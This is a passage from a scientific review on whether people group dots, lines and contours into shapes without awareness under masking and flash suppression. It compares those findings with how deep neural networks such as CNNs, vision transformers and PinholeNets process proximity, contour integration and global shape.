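In *Can perceptual grouping unfold in the absence of awareness?*, Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) compared two ways of hiding the same primes. For similarity, the prime was a square array of 36 dots in alternating light and dark columns or rows. For connectedness, it was an array of 16 dots of one shade, with short lines joining them into columns or rows. The target was four or five thick vertical or horizontal lines. On every trial, people pressed a key for the target's orientation as fast as they could, then rated the prime's visibility from 0 ("I saw nothing") to 3 ("I clearly saw a pattern of circles").

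Under sandwich masking, a random pattern of light and dark specks appeared for 100 milliseconds, then the prime for 40, another pattern of specks for 60, and finally the target. Under CFS, the target followed 200, 400, 600 or 800 milliseconds after the prime began. Four separate groups of 17 to 20 people contributed to the results:

| Cue and method | Rated 0 when there was a prime | Rated 0 when there was none | Priming at rating 0 | Priming at ratings 2 and 3 |
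|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, masking | 67% | 77% | 19 ms | 28 ms |
| Connectedness, masking | 53% | 55% | 21 ms | 25 ms |
| Similarity, CFS | 56–60% | 74% | None detected | 19 ms |
| Connectedness, CFS | 58–62% | 84% | None detected | 45 ms |

Primes rated 0 changed response times by about 21 milliseconds under masking and 0.4 under CFS, averaged over the two cues. The difference between the methods was significant (p < 0.0001) and did not depend on the cue. Among primes rated 1, or barely visible, connected dots produced priming of 44 to 47 milliseconds under both methods, whereas light and dark dots produced none or a slight effect in the wrong direction. Kimchi and colleagues speculate that similarity is harder to see and that people's uncertainty about it held back the primed response.

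Kimchi and colleagues used no objective test, and they acknowledge that people might have applied the rating scale differently under the two methods. If people were more reluctant to report seeing masked primes, the priming at rating 0 could come from primes they had glimpsed. The trials without a prime allow a rough check. If any rating above 0 counts as a "yes", the group averages give a $d'$ of about 0.3 for similarity and 0.05 for connectedness under masking, compared with 0.45 and 0.76 under CFS. People therefore detected the masked primes less well than the suppressed ones, yet the masked primes had the larger effect. This calculation ignores differences between people, and each person had only 16 masking trials without a prime, but it makes leftover visibility an unlikely reason for the difference between the methods.

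### Why the methods disagree

Kimchi and colleagues think CFS stops the signal at an earlier stage than masking does. If grouping into columns occurs beyond V1 and V2, or depends on feedback from higher areas, CFS would prevent it. If Lamme is right about how masking works, masking should disrupt feedback, so priming that survives it suggests that the grouping occurs during the feedforward sweep through those higher areas. On that reading, the results support the conjecture that unconscious grouping is the grouping that a single feedforward pass can do.

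Devyatko, Sabary and Kimchi (2019), in *Perceptual organization of line configurations*, reject the explanation that continuous flash suppression (CFS) lets too little of the display through, because the same primes affected responses under CFS on the trials when people saw them. But suppression had failed on those trials, so they provide little evidence about how much signal arrived when it succeeded.

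Timing differed too. The masked primes began 100 milliseconds before the target, about where priming tends to be largest, while the primes suppressed by CFS began at least 200 milliseconds before it. For unseen primes under CFS, the differences at the four intervals were 17, −11, 0 and −6 milliseconds for similarity and −7, −13, −3 and 21 for connectedness. This looks like scatter around zero, and visible primes produced priming at the same intervals, so timing is probably not the whole explanation. But the evidence for a true zero is modest, with Bayes factors of 2.7 and 3.2. Failure under CFS is therefore a poor reason to drop either cue from the list of those that work under masking, where both produced priming.

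In motion-induced blindness, people look at a few bright, stationary dots surrounded by a moving pattern, and the dots seem to vanish for seconds at a time although they remain on the screen. According to Kimchi and colleagues, Mitroff and Scholl showed in 2005 that proximity, connectedness, good continuation and common region can all group elements during this blindness.

Later work suggests caution about what this method measures. Devyatko and Pastukhov (2018), in *Extrinsic grouping factors in motion-induced blindness*, had 15 people hold down a key for each of two dots whenever that dot was invisible. Joining the dots with a line reduced the time for which at least one was missing, but it did not make them vanish or return together more often. Surrounding both dots with a single moving pattern, instead of giving each its own, made them vanish and return together more often but did not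 reduce the time for which at least one was missing. The line therefore grouped the dots only if the mark of a group is resisting suppression rather than vanishing together, and a long line may resist suppression just because it gives the eye more to see. Dots that vanish together may also have formed a group while they were still visible.

### Dots and line shapes in 16 networks

In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, Biscione and Bowers (2022) tested 16 networks with displays that James Pomerantz and colleagues had designed for people. Twelve of the networks were trained on labelled photographs. Four of these are ViTs and eight are CNNs, including AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet-152 and three inspired by the primate visual system. The other four networks learned without labels: two ViTs, a CNN called SimCLR, and PredNet, which learned from car-camera video to predict the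 next frame. PredNet and two of the primate-inspired CNNs have recurrent connections, so the other 13 networks are feedforward.

In the human experiments, people saw four images in a square and had to find the one that differed. In the base version, each image contained one dot, which was in a different place in the odd image. In the composite version, the experimenters added an identical dot to all four images. People found the odd image 0.38 seconds faster when the added dot was close to the original dot in one image and far from it in the others, even though the added dot carries no information about which image is odd and by itself should only clutter the display. They were 0.22 seconds faster when the two dots differed in orientation, forming a pair that tilted differently in the odd image. They were 0.36 seconds faster when the images differed in linearity, with a further added dot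 making three dots line up in either the odd image or the other three, but not both. Pomerantz calls such a gain a configural superiority effect, because people respond to a relation that no single dot has.

The networks produce no response times. Biscione and Bowers therefore recorded the activity of every unit in a layer for each image and took the distance between two images' activity as a measure of how well the layer tells them apart. If $D$ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of activity values, the network's configural effect is

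$$CE = \frac{D_{\text{composite}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{composite}} + D_{\text{base}}}$$

The value lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the added dots make the images easier to tell apart.

In a layer with two units, the base images might produce activity of (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are 2.83 apart, and the composite images (6, 2) and (2, 6), which are 5.66 apart. The configural effect is then (5.66 − 2.83)/(5.66 + 2.83), or 0.33, even though only the strength of the activity has changed and not its pattern. Biscione and Bowers also used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activity vectors and ignores their magnitudes. In this example it is 0.6 for both pairs, so the effect measured this way is zero.

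With 500 randomly generated sets of dots, the CNNs trained on labelled photographs generally behaved like people at the output layer. Proximity and linearity made the images easier to tell apart, and orientation did so in half of these networks. As in people, the proximity effect was largest and the orientation effect smallest. VGG19 showed this pattern most weakly. The number of added dots cannot explain the order, since the linearity displays contain the most dots. The ViTs trained with labels responded to proximity but not consistently to orientation or linearity, and on plain backgrounds some lost the proximity effect too. PredNet and the two ViTs trained without labels showed reversed effects.

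In nearly every network, the human-like pattern was absent before the output layer. The effect was almost zero in the early layers and strongly negative in the middle layers, where the dots that help people find the odd image made the images harder to distinguish.

The zero effect in the early layers is partly due to the size of the receptive fields. Biscione and Bowers kept the dots of the base displays at least 20 pixels apart, while units in the first four convolutional layers of VGG19 have calculated receptive fields at most 14 pixels wide. If no unit's field contains both the original dot and the added one, the added dot changes the activity for both images in the same way, so the distance between them stays the same and the effect is zero. The reversal in the middle layers must have another cause. Units whose fields cover both dots may respond so strongly to the added dot in either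 image that the other dot's movement has less effect on their activity. Such a loss across many units could also hide a gain in a few, so some units may code the relation between the dots even when the value for the whole layer is negative, and a trained classifier might still detect it.

The results also depend on how distance is measured. With cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, all the effects became much weaker, and some positive effects at the output turned negative. Biscione and Bowers prefer Euclidean distance because networks use the strength of activity in their internal computations. This is a good reason for the middle layers but is less convincing for the output, where the network simply picks the category with the highest score. They reply that further layers, if added, could use the strength of the output activity. The agreement with people depends at least partly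 on how strongly the output units respond.

Networks matched people less well on displays made of line segments. In one of Pomerantz's sets, people distinguish two diagonal lines much faster when extra lines turn one of them into a triangle. Biscione and Bowers focused on the five sets in which added lines speed people up most. All the networks trained with labels gained from the added lines at the output in three of these sets, but only three networks gained in all five. Almost every network also gained in at least one of the five sets in which added lines slow people down most. Across all 17 sets, no network's effects correlated significantly with people's. Familiarity with triangles does not seem to explain the successes, because most networks still showed the effect when the extra lines formed an unfamiliar shape.

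AlexNet was a partial exception to the rule that grouping appears only at the end. It showed positive effects at the output and also in its several fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Most of the other CNNs have only one such layer, the last. Human-like effects in CNNs may therefore require units that combine information from the whole image, though Biscione and Bowers do not know why. The ViTs have fully connected layers throughout but did no better. Recurrent connections made no obvious difference.

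### Stripes without dots

Most of these experiments share a weakness. A display of alternating light and dark columns is also a coarse pattern of stripes, so a single filter can respond to its orientation without grouping any dots.

The measurements in Kimchi and colleagues' experiment show how coarse the stripes are. Each dot is 0.35° wide and the gaps are 0.43°, so neighbouring columns are 0.78° apart. One full cycle takes in a light column and a dark one:

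$$f = \frac{1}{2 \times (0.35° + 0.43°)} = \frac{1}{1.56°} \approx 0.64 \text{ cycles per degree}$$

Suppose a filter blurs the display enough to erase the dots. The light dots have a luminance of 31.2 candelas per square metre, the dark ones 7.4 and the background 18.2, and the dots cover about 16 per cent of the array. After blurring, the light columns become stripes of about 20.3 and the dark columns stripes of about 16.5, a contrast of 10 per cent. For a horizontal filter of the same size, the light and dark dots almost cancel, because each row contains equal numbers of them. The vertical filter therefore signals "vertical", which is all the response requires. The target's five lines, if they span its full width, repeat at about 0.87 cycles per degree, less than half an octave from the frequency of the prime's stripes, so some neurons could well respond to both prime and target.

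The same account may also explain proximity. In a lattice with dots closer together vertically than horizontally, moderate blurring merges the dots within each column before it merges the columns, leaving vertical stripes. The idea that such simple measurements could predict grouping is old. Jimenez and Montoro (2018), in *Illusory Form Perception and Perceptual Grouping Operations*, cite a 1995 paper by Ben-Av and Sagi whose title states that intensity autocorrelations can predict experimental results on grouping by similarity and proximity. An autocorrelation measures how well an image matches a shifted copy of itself. It contains the same information as the strength of the image's stripes at every width and orientation.

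The shortcut is even simpler for connectedness, because the lines that join Kimchi and colleagues' dots into columns are themselves vertical, each 0.63° long and 0.1° wide. A V1 neuron that responds to one of these lines could start the correct key press even without the dots. The 21-millisecond priming effect therefore does not show that people group by connectedness under masking, and this display does not test the prediction that such grouping would fail.

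Whether a filter's response counts as grouping depends partly on the definition. A neuron tuned to a run of dots performs base grouping in Roelfsema's sense. But the same neuron would respond at least as well to a faint grating with no dots, and its response does not indicate which dots belong together.

The similarity experiments by Montoro and colleagues and by Kimchi and colleagues don't rule out the filter, because both grouped elements by luminance. Moore and Egeth's railway track doesn't rule it out either, because blurring black discs among white ones leaves dark converging bars. Devyatko and colleagues usefully tested whether hidden primes affect responses through their elements separately from whether they do so through the overall configuration, but they used squares and diamonds instead of rows and columns.

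*Perceptual grouping and attention* describes the most informative result, from a 2008 experiment by Lo and Yeh. They used Moore and Egeth's method with elements that differed in orientation. If the elements are otherwise alike, blurring turns them all the same grey, so a coarse filter cannot detect the pattern. People who did not notice the pattern showed a grouping effect when the display lasted 500 milliseconds, but not when it lasted 200. Grouping without noticing can therefore use more than coarse brightness, but it seems to take longer, which fits poorly with a single fast pass. The experiment tested unattended displays, so it does not show what grouping would survive masking.

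Dots whose light centre and dark surround average out to the background would make a cleaner test, because blurring removes them completely. A masked version of Rock and Brosgole's slanted beads would also help, since the columns people saw in that experiment differed from those in the retinal image.

Biscione and Bowers do not rule out the filter explanation for networks either. The dots in each display were either all lighter or all darker than the background, so a unit that covers two of them could respond to their tilt as if they were one elongated blob. This might explain the networks' sensitivity to orientation, and perhaps to proximity, without any grouping of separate dots.

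### How far people and networks agree

The networks match unconscious grouping in people best on proximity. Arrangements of nearby elements affect people who do not see them, and proximity has the largest effect at the output of CNNs trained on labelled photographs. Similarity by brightness works under masking in people, but Biscione and Bowers did not test it, so the comparison must rely on similarity tests that others ran on 45 models in 2026. Connectedness cannot yet be compared fairly, because the orientation of the connecting lines could have produced the masked priming in people, and the line shapes shown to the networks mixed connectedness with closure and symmetry.

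Even on proximity, the networks and people show an effect in the same direction but arrive at it differently. If masked priming reflects the feedforward sweep, people relate nearby dots early enough to influence a key press within a fraction of a second. In most of the networks, the middle layers lose the distinction that proximity should sharpen, and it reappears only in the object-category scores. The human results that Biscione and Bowers used also came from people who could see the dots clearly. A CNN that ranks proximity above linearity and orientation therefore resembles conscious perception on this test, and nobody has measured whether masked dots would give the same order.

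## Aligned contours, global shape and symmetry

Suppose someone draws a square and erases all but eight short strokes. An observer can link each stroke to the ones it lines up with, which is called contour integration. She can also recognise that the strokes form a square, and would still do so if it were smaller or made of dots. She may notice that the left half mirrors the right. A visual system could link the strokes without representing a square, and it could detect mirror symmetry in an inkblot with no familiar shape. Experiments on displays that people don't consciously see have not always tested these abilities separately, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

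### Linking unseen segments

Schwarzkopf and Rees (2010), in *Interpreting local visual features as a global shape requires awareness*, built squares and diamonds from eight small elements. The outlines of a square and a diamond of the same size cross at eight points when one is laid over the other. In some displays, a striped patch was placed at each of these points, so the two shapes differed only in the orientation of the patches, which were horizontal and vertical for the square and oblique for the diamond. In others, round dots marked the corners and the middles of the sides, so the shapes differed only in the positions of the dots.

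People saw a prime for 267 milliseconds and, half a second after it vanished, a probe, and they pressed a key for "square" or "diamond". On half the trials the light and dark parts of the prime swapped at 120 hertz, so fast that the prime blended into the grey background. The table shows when a prime of the same shape as the probe made responses faster:

| Prime | Probe | Visible prime | Invisible prime |
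|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Dots | Faster | Faster |
| Dots | Patches | Faster | No effect |
| Patches | Patches | Faster | No effect |
| Patches | Dots | Faster | Faster |
| Patches | Smaller patches | Faster | No effect |
| Patches | Smaller dots | No effect | No effect |

The first four rows come from the first two experiments. The main analysis of those experiments excluded two of the nine participants because visible primes of one kind did not speed up their responses to probes of the other kind. Including them gave similar results.

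Surprisingly, in the fourth row, unseen patches sped up responses to dots in places where the prime had shown nothing. Schwarzkopf and Rees think that activity spread from each patch through lateral connections in V1. In tree shrews, these connections preferentially link neurons whose receptive fields lie along the line of the patch, so the activity would have reached the places where the dots of the matching shape were about to appear. The effect disappeared with a smaller probe, whose dots were elsewhere.

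When the patches were identical, invisible primes did not help people judge the probe, perhaps because judging such a probe amounts to judging orientation. In a further experiment, randomly placed patches formed no shape, and people just had to judge whether the patches were oblique. Only visible primes helped with this task.

If lateral connections produce the benefit, that counts against the conjecture about a single feedforward pass, because lateral connections are recurrent. But response times cannot show which connections are responsible. A neuron in a later area whose receptive field covers both a patch and the empty stretch beside it might produce the same benefit in one pass.

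Huang, Urale and colleagues (2023), in *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*, looked for the spreading activity directly. They scanned the brains of eight people who viewed the same kinds of shape for 15 seconds at a time, flickering either slowly enough to see or at 120 hertz. They excluded one person because the flicker had apparently failed to hide the shapes. In the other seven, the unseen shapes produced weak but repeatable patterns of activity in V1 and V2, generally below the level for a blank screen. When they mapped these patterns back onto the visual field, they found no sign of activity along the sides of the unseen patch-defined shapes. They suggest that lateral connections might make neurons easier to excite without making them fire. This would be consistent with the priming result, but it is hard to test with a scanner.

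A different display gives more direct evidence of good continuation. *Unconscious Perception of Continuity During Visual Suppression* (Zhang and Ro, 2024), a conference abstract, describes crosses made of a horizontal and a vertical set of parallel lines. The centre lines continued through the crossing in only one set, so that set seemed to lie in front. A mask or a magnetic pulse to early visual cortex hid the cross. When people reported being unaware of it, they still named the continuous set more often than chance, about equally well with both methods. Because Zhang and Ro selected these trials by people's reports, they may have included some in which people glimpsed the cross. A local filter at the centre of the cross could also identify the continuous set, since only that set has lines there.

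The evidence for unattended displays comes from brain signals. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, shapes made of short line segments changed the EEG of people who reported no shape. *High-density scalp EEG data acquired in an inattentional blindness paradigm* (Nobre, Nikolaev and Wagemans, 2019) provides recordings from a modified version of an earlier experiment of this type, with a detailed check on awareness. Thirty people watched a ring of red discs for one that dimmed, while white segments behind the ring sometimes formed a square or a diamond. In the first session, the square appeared on about 240 of 610 trials. Afterwards, 13 people said they had not noticed a shape, and gave low ratings for how confident they were that they had seen the square and how often they had seen it.

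Those ratings are useful because the questionnaire also listed shapes that had never appeared. The 13 people gave the square an average confidence of 2.2 out of 5, less than the 3.1 they gave an X pattern that was never there. Among the 17 people who had noticed something, the square averaged 4.2. These ratings make it less likely that the 13 had seen the square but were too cautious to say so, a worry raised by the results of Nartker and colleagues. In the second session, after the questionnaire had alerted them to it, all 30 noticed the square. Nobre and colleagues' paper presents the recordings and questionnaires without analysing the EEG, so it supports the earlier experiments' method more than their result.

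### Whole shapes from unseen fragments

Schwarzkopf and Rees concluded that people need awareness to interpret local features as a global shape, because unseen primes had no effect on smaller probes. The visible primes weaken this argument, because they sped up responses to smaller patches but not to smaller dots, and people can answer from orientation alone with patches. So nothing in the experiment required a representation of "square" that survives a change of size, even when people saw the prime. The probe also appeared 767 milliseconds after the prime began, so an unseen shape could have been represented briefly and then lost.

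Huang and colleagues' scans are similarly hard to interpret. The patterns for dots and patches resembled each other when the shapes were visible but not when they were invisible. Most of that resemblance had to do with something other than shape, because the patterns for visible squares also resembled those for visible diamonds. It is therefore only weak evidence of a shared code for shape that depends on awareness. When Huang and colleagues subtracted one shape's pattern from the other's to isolate the difference, they got a repeatable result for visible dots in V2 and V3, and for invisible patches in V1 and V2. In the higher areas, where one would expect a code for whole shapes, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more, so it could have missed a weaker code.

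Masking experiments with shorter delays are better suited to the question. Sabary, Devyatko and Kimchi (2020), in *The role of visual awareness in processing of global structure*, used two primes, a large diamond made of 12 small stars and a large square made of 12 small triangles. Each prime appeared for 40 milliseconds between two masks, and the target appeared 100 milliseconds after the prime began. In one block the target was a diamond or square made of circles, so only the large shape could match the prime. In the other it was a circle made of stars or triangles, so only the small elements could match. The targets were smaller than the primes to rule out effects tied to retinal location.

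When people reported seeing nothing, the prime's small elements changed their response times by 20 milliseconds, while its large shape changed them by about 5, which was not significant. When people saw the prime, the large shape had an effect of 23 milliseconds and the small elements had none. The unseen primes seem to have been well hidden. People gave the lowest visibility rating on 52 per cent of trials with a prime and 56 per cent of trials without one. If any higher rating counts as "yes", these averages give a $d'$ of only about 0.1.

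Sabary and colleagues ran a second experiment with four large elements instead of 12 small ones. Again, the unseen elements affected responses but the unseen overall shape did not. However, the overall shape also had no effect when people saw the prime, which the researchers had expected because such patterns took much longer to organise in earlier work. The second experiment therefore cannot show that the effect of overall shape depends on awareness.

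Timing may matter a lot. Sabary and colleagues describe an experiment by Jimenez, Montoro and Luna (2017) that used large squares and diamonds made of discs with wedges cut out. These primes sped up responses when the mask appeared 53 milliseconds after the prime began, but not when it appeared after 27 (Devyatko and colleagues give 23). Sabary and colleagues' own interval, 40 milliseconds, falls between the two. Sabary and colleagues doubt the positive result because Jimenez and colleagues measured visibility in a separate block, where some people did better than chance. The objection is fair, but visibility and processing time both increase with the interval, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

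Devyatko and colleagues found shape priming with the mask at 40 milliseconds. Their primes were squares and diamonds made of four corners, with gaps covering a quarter of each side, and the targets were again smaller. Unseen primes changed response times by about 17 milliseconds in each of two experiments. Primes made of four side lines, without corners, changed them by 18 milliseconds. When people saw the primes, the effects ranged from 54 to 108 milliseconds. Continuous flash suppression abolished the effect, as it had for rows and columns.

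As with Kimchi and colleagues' connected dots, orientation alone could explain the effect here, since a square's lines are all horizontal or vertical and a diamond's are all oblique. Devyatko and colleagues' second set of targets helps check this, because these targets shared the orientation of the prime's elements but not its overall shape. With corner primes, they showed no effect in one experiment (0.7 milliseconds) and an inconclusive effect of 8 milliseconds in the other. With side-line primes, the effect was 21 milliseconds, slightly larger than for targets that shared the prime's shape. Orientation alone could therefore explain the result for side lines, but it does not easily explain the results for corners.

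The corners may have produced unconscious priming, unlike Sabary and colleagues' stars and triangles, because they leave less of the shape to reconstruct. Three-quarters of the outline is present, and the corners' arms line up across each gap. According to Devyatko and colleagues, Breitmeyer and colleagues (2005) also found unconscious priming from corners but none from side lines with gaps twice as large. Sabary and colleagues similarly conclude that people can form a shape without awareness when collinearity makes it simple. If so, the priming from unseen corners is better evidence of contour integration over short distances than of recovering a shape from scattered parts.

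### How firm are the failures?

Sabary and colleagues' test of a 12-element shape gave a Bayes factor of 3.4 in favour of no effect. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of no effect at about 77 per cent (3.4/4.4). This evidence is too weak to settle the question, especially since Prieto and colleagues describe a later study by Jimenez and colleagues which found that unseen elements did combine into a global shape.

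The two studies also defined "unseen" differently. Sabary and colleagues kept the trials on which people gave the lowest rating. Jimenez and colleagues measured each person's $d'$ in a separate block and used a regression to predict the priming of someone whose $d'$ is zero:

$$\text{priming}_i = a + b\,d'_i$$

The intercept $a$ is the estimate of unconscious priming. Because any measurement of $d'$ is noisy, an ordinary regression makes the slope $b$ too shallow and can make $a$ too high. Suppose the true slope is 20 milliseconds, the average $d'$ is 0.5 and the average priming is 10 milliseconds. The true intercept is then 10 − 20 × 0.5, or zero. If half the variation in measured $d'$ is noise, the fitted slope falls to 10 and the intercept rises to 10 − 10 × 0.5, or 5 milliseconds, even though there is no unconscious priming. Jimenez and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the regression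 that corrects for this error.

Prieto and colleagues applied several of these methods to the same people in four new experiments with large shapes made of 12 small elements. Two experiments tested the large shape and two tested the elements, each with the mask at 40 or 53 milliseconds. In one block people responded only to the target, in another they responded to the target and judged the prime, and in a third they judged only the prime. The measures of awareness correlated highly, but the methods led to different conclusions about how much of the unseen prime people had processed.

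Data collection in those experiments also stopped once the Bayes factor for the regression reached 3 in either direction, after a minimum of 20 people. This rule tends to produce modest evidence, whether for or against an effect. For now, it is reasonable to guess that masking prevents people from grouping scattered elements into a global shape when the elements are shown for about 40 milliseconds. A slightly longer interval or another definition of unawareness could easily change that conclusion.

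### How a feedforward network detects a contour

Contour integration is the better-understood ability in networks. Doshi and colleagues trained AlexNet first on photographs and then on displays of 256 small striped patches in a jittered grid. In half the displays, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path. The other half were copies of these displays with the same 12 patches randomly rotated in place. Neither density nor position could reveal the path, so the network had to use the patches' orientations relative to one another.

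Doshi and colleagues tested whether such a network might still be using a shortcut. They traced its decisions back to the pixels that influenced them most. For classifiers on late layers, these pixels lay along the path, and they had more influence when the patches were aligned than when the same patches were misaligned. The pixels were scattered for a classifier on the second layer, which was right only 59.6 per cent of the time. Doshi and colleagues also shifted the patches sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, half the width of a patch. Neighbouring patches stayed close together and similar in orientation but were no longer aligned, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The network was therefore using good continuation rather than proximity combined with similarity.

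To find out what made this possible, they built versions of AlexNet with the same number of layers and filters but much smaller receptive fields, which they called PinholeNets. The patches stood about 32 pixels apart. After training on contours from the last convolutional layer, the networks performed as follows:

| Network | Receptive field in that layer | Object recognition | Contour detection |
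|---|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| PinholeNet P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half-trained on objects | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | About 56% | 88.8% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent on the contour task and 0.1 per cent on the object task. The smallest PinholeNet, whose units respond to less than a whole patch, recognises objects nearly as well as AlexNet but can hardly detect contours. The half-trained AlexNet shows that better object recognition does not explain the difference in contour detection.

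A large receptive field is not enough if the network reaches it in a single step. PinholeNets have fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, where every unit receives input from the whole image. When Doshi and colleagues trained the networks from one of these layers, the two smallest PinholeNets still did poorly, because each feature available to that layer covered at most one patch. Networks whose filters spanned more than one patch did better, and AlexNet did best. Doshi and colleagues propose that early layers find pairs and short runs of patches that happen to line up, and that later layers, with wider fields, discard the accidental runs until the long path remains. Like incremental grouping, this process builds the contour in stages, but the stages are successive layers and don't require feedback.

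A network that can detect contours may still differ from people in which ones it detects easily. Doshi and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of displays and asked which display in each pair contained a path. The path turned by 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees from one patch to the next. Among the 78 people included in the analysis, accuracy fell as the path became more jagged, and some pairs were reliably harder than others with the same amount of turning.

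A trained network gives the same answer every time, so Doshi and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured the right display. If $r$ is the activity of the output unit for "contour present", the strength of the signal for a pair is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{contour}} - r_{\text{no contour}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

They then correlated $s$ with the percentage of people who got each pair right. Noise in people's scores limits how high this correlation can go. The scores from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.65, and the standard correction for using only half the people gives a ceiling of $2 \times 0.65/(1 + 0.65)$, or 0.79.

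An AlexNet trained on paths of every curvature had a correlation of only 0.19 with human performance, and it detected jagged paths better than people did. Doshi and colleagues then trained 16 more copies, each on a single amount of turning from 0 to 30 degrees. The copy trained on 20 degrees matched people best, with a correlation of 0.77, almost at the ceiling. Its accuracy fell with curvature much as people's did, although it was never trained on human answers. Other copies, trained on turns of 60 and 75 degrees, had negative correlations, meaning they tended to do better on the pairs that people found harder.

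Doshi and colleagues chose 20 degrees by comparing the copies with people, so the figure describes how well such a network can be made to match people. The choice was fairly robust, since classifiers on other layers also matched people best when trained on turns within about 4 degrees of it. They claim that a feedforward hierarchy is sufficient and that ordinary training on photographs lacks some ingredient. They allow that lateral connections in the brain may strengthen responses to aligned segments before later areas combine them.

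More modern architectures did not solve the problem. When the networks had not been trained on contours, a linear classifier reached about 69 per cent accuracy on the layers of ResNet-50 and 58 per cent on those of a ViT. The second figure probably underestimates what the ViT encodes, because Doshi and colleagues read only the extra vector that collects information for classification. If the individual patches' vectors carried information about their neighbours, this test could have missed it.

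Doshi and colleagues found a similar gap between networks with and without task-specific training, in a task that depends on a wider arrangement. People find it hard to judge which way two short vertical lines are offset when a shape surrounds them, but adding more copies of the shape makes the judgement easier, an effect called uncrowding. VGG19 trained only on photographs could not make the judgement with any surrounding shape. After training on offset lines with shapes beside them, some of the trained networks showed uncrowding when the lines were inside the shapes. Of eight training runs, typically one failed, and about two of the other seven gave a clear effect. AlexNet never learned the task. A feedforward network can therefore show uncrowding, but is unlikely to do so by default.

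### Whole shapes in networks

Networks trained on photographs can recognise silhouettes to a degree, which requires some information about shape. Baker and colleagues (2018) investigated what sort of information the networks use, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The central comparison, as described by Jarvers and Neumann (2023) in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, was between two kinds of altered silhouette. Some were cut up and reassembled in the wrong arrangement, which preserved most of the local outline, while others kept their arrangement but had saw-tooth edges. People did badly with the rearranged silhouettes and well with the jagged ones, whereas the networks did better with the rearranged silhouettes than with the jagged ones.

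A cut leaves new edges that could mislead a network or a person. Baker and Elder (2022), whose work Jarvers and Neumann also review, used a subtler change. They flipped the top half of an animal's silhouette from left to right and rejoined it to the bottom half, making a "Frankenstein" animal with nearly all its local contours intact. People recognised these animals less well than the originals, but the networks recognised both equally well. This held for convolutional networks, vision transformers, CORnet (which has recurrent connections) and a network trained to rely more on shape than texture.

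Turning the silhouettes upside down impaired both people's and networks' performance. In people, it did less damage to the Frankenstein animals than to the originals, perhaps because the Frankensteins had less global shape to disrupt. The networks showed no such difference. However, they had been trained on photographs, and networks often perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Jarvers and Neumann point out that a network might use global shape in a photograph of a cat but rely on the ears when only a silhouette is available.

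Jarvers and Neumann also suspected that testing only a network's final answer misses what happens in earlier layers. They compared activity for photographs and silhouettes after degrading either local or global shape. Plain convolutional networks did not integrate shape globally in any layer. Networks with recurrent or residual connections had a weak preference for intact global shape in their middle layers, but this preference disappeared towards the output. This would explain why CORnet failed Baker and Elder's test despite its recurrent connections.

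A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output:

$$z_{\ell+1} = z_\ell + f_\ell(z_\ell)$$

Every signal goes forward, but if all the functions $f_\ell$ were the same, this would be a recurrent network unrolled, with one copy per time step. That may partly explain why the two kinds of network behaved alike. Their agreement is a reason not to treat weak sensitivity to global shape as a sign of actual recurrent connections.

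Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) ran by far the largest test, reported in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with scattered elements, either dots or short segments that followed the direction of the outline, and varied how many elements remained. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among 12 categories. The researchers gave the same test to 1,038 models. For some models they used the model's own object labels, and for all of them they trained a linear classifier on the second-to-last layer with 120 extra fragmented pictures.

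With $x$ as the percentage of elements present, average accuracy roughly followed these curves, the last two for models trained in advance on ordinary image collections:

$$\text{people: } 0.29\ln x - 0.51, \qquad \text{classifier: } 0.09\ln x + 0.03, \qquad \text{own labels: } 0.04\ln x - 0.03$$

With 12 per cent of the outline elements shown, people and the classifiers were both right 20 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. With all the elements shown, people were right about 83 per cent of the time, the classifiers 44 per cent and the models' own labels 15 per cent. Adding more elements helped the models much less than it helped people.

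Accuracy differed widely between models. Training set size accounted for much of the variation, with a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, while the type of architecture mattered little. Models trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also came close using only its own answers, but it writes those answers step by step and feeds each step back in, so it is not strictly a feedforward network.

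People also did better with segments than with dots, as did most models. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the "integration bias". It was larger in models trained on more data and in models that recognised more of the objects, and they conclude that models learn contour integration from data. The measure does not quite establish that, because a segment indicates the direction of the outline at its location and a dot does not, so a system that collected local clues without linking them would also benefit from segments. Turning each segment at random, as Doshi and colleagues did with their patches, would be a stricter control.

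Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small residual networks directly on fragmented pictures. The networks developed an integration bias and relied on shape over texture more strongly than a network trained to do so, but they were slightly worse at recognizing ordinary photographs.

### Do people and networks lose the shape at the same point?

People who do not consciously see a display seem to process its parts but not its overall shape, and the same seems true of networks trained on photographs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that the networks have access to local contour features but apparently not to global shape. Schwarzkopf and Rees describe unseen shapes in much the same terms.

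The parallel is weaker when we compare which parts of grouping survive. Ordinary object-trained networks keep features such as the curve of an ear but are poor at linking separate segments. In people, some linking appears to survive, at least across the short gaps between the corners used by Devyatko and colleagues. It probably survives only in part, because collinearity produces a much weaker EEG signal under masking. Still, people seem to fail a step later than the networks do, when they have to combine scattered elements into a shape.

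The failures in people and networks may also have different causes. If masking removes a shape by disrupting recurrent processing, then restoring that processing should restore the shape. Networks have improved little with added recurrence but a lot with more training data. With enough suitable training, a feedforward network can follow a 12-element path that is too long for any unit in its early layers to cover. A network's failure with whole shapes is therefore poor evidence that the task needs more than one pass.

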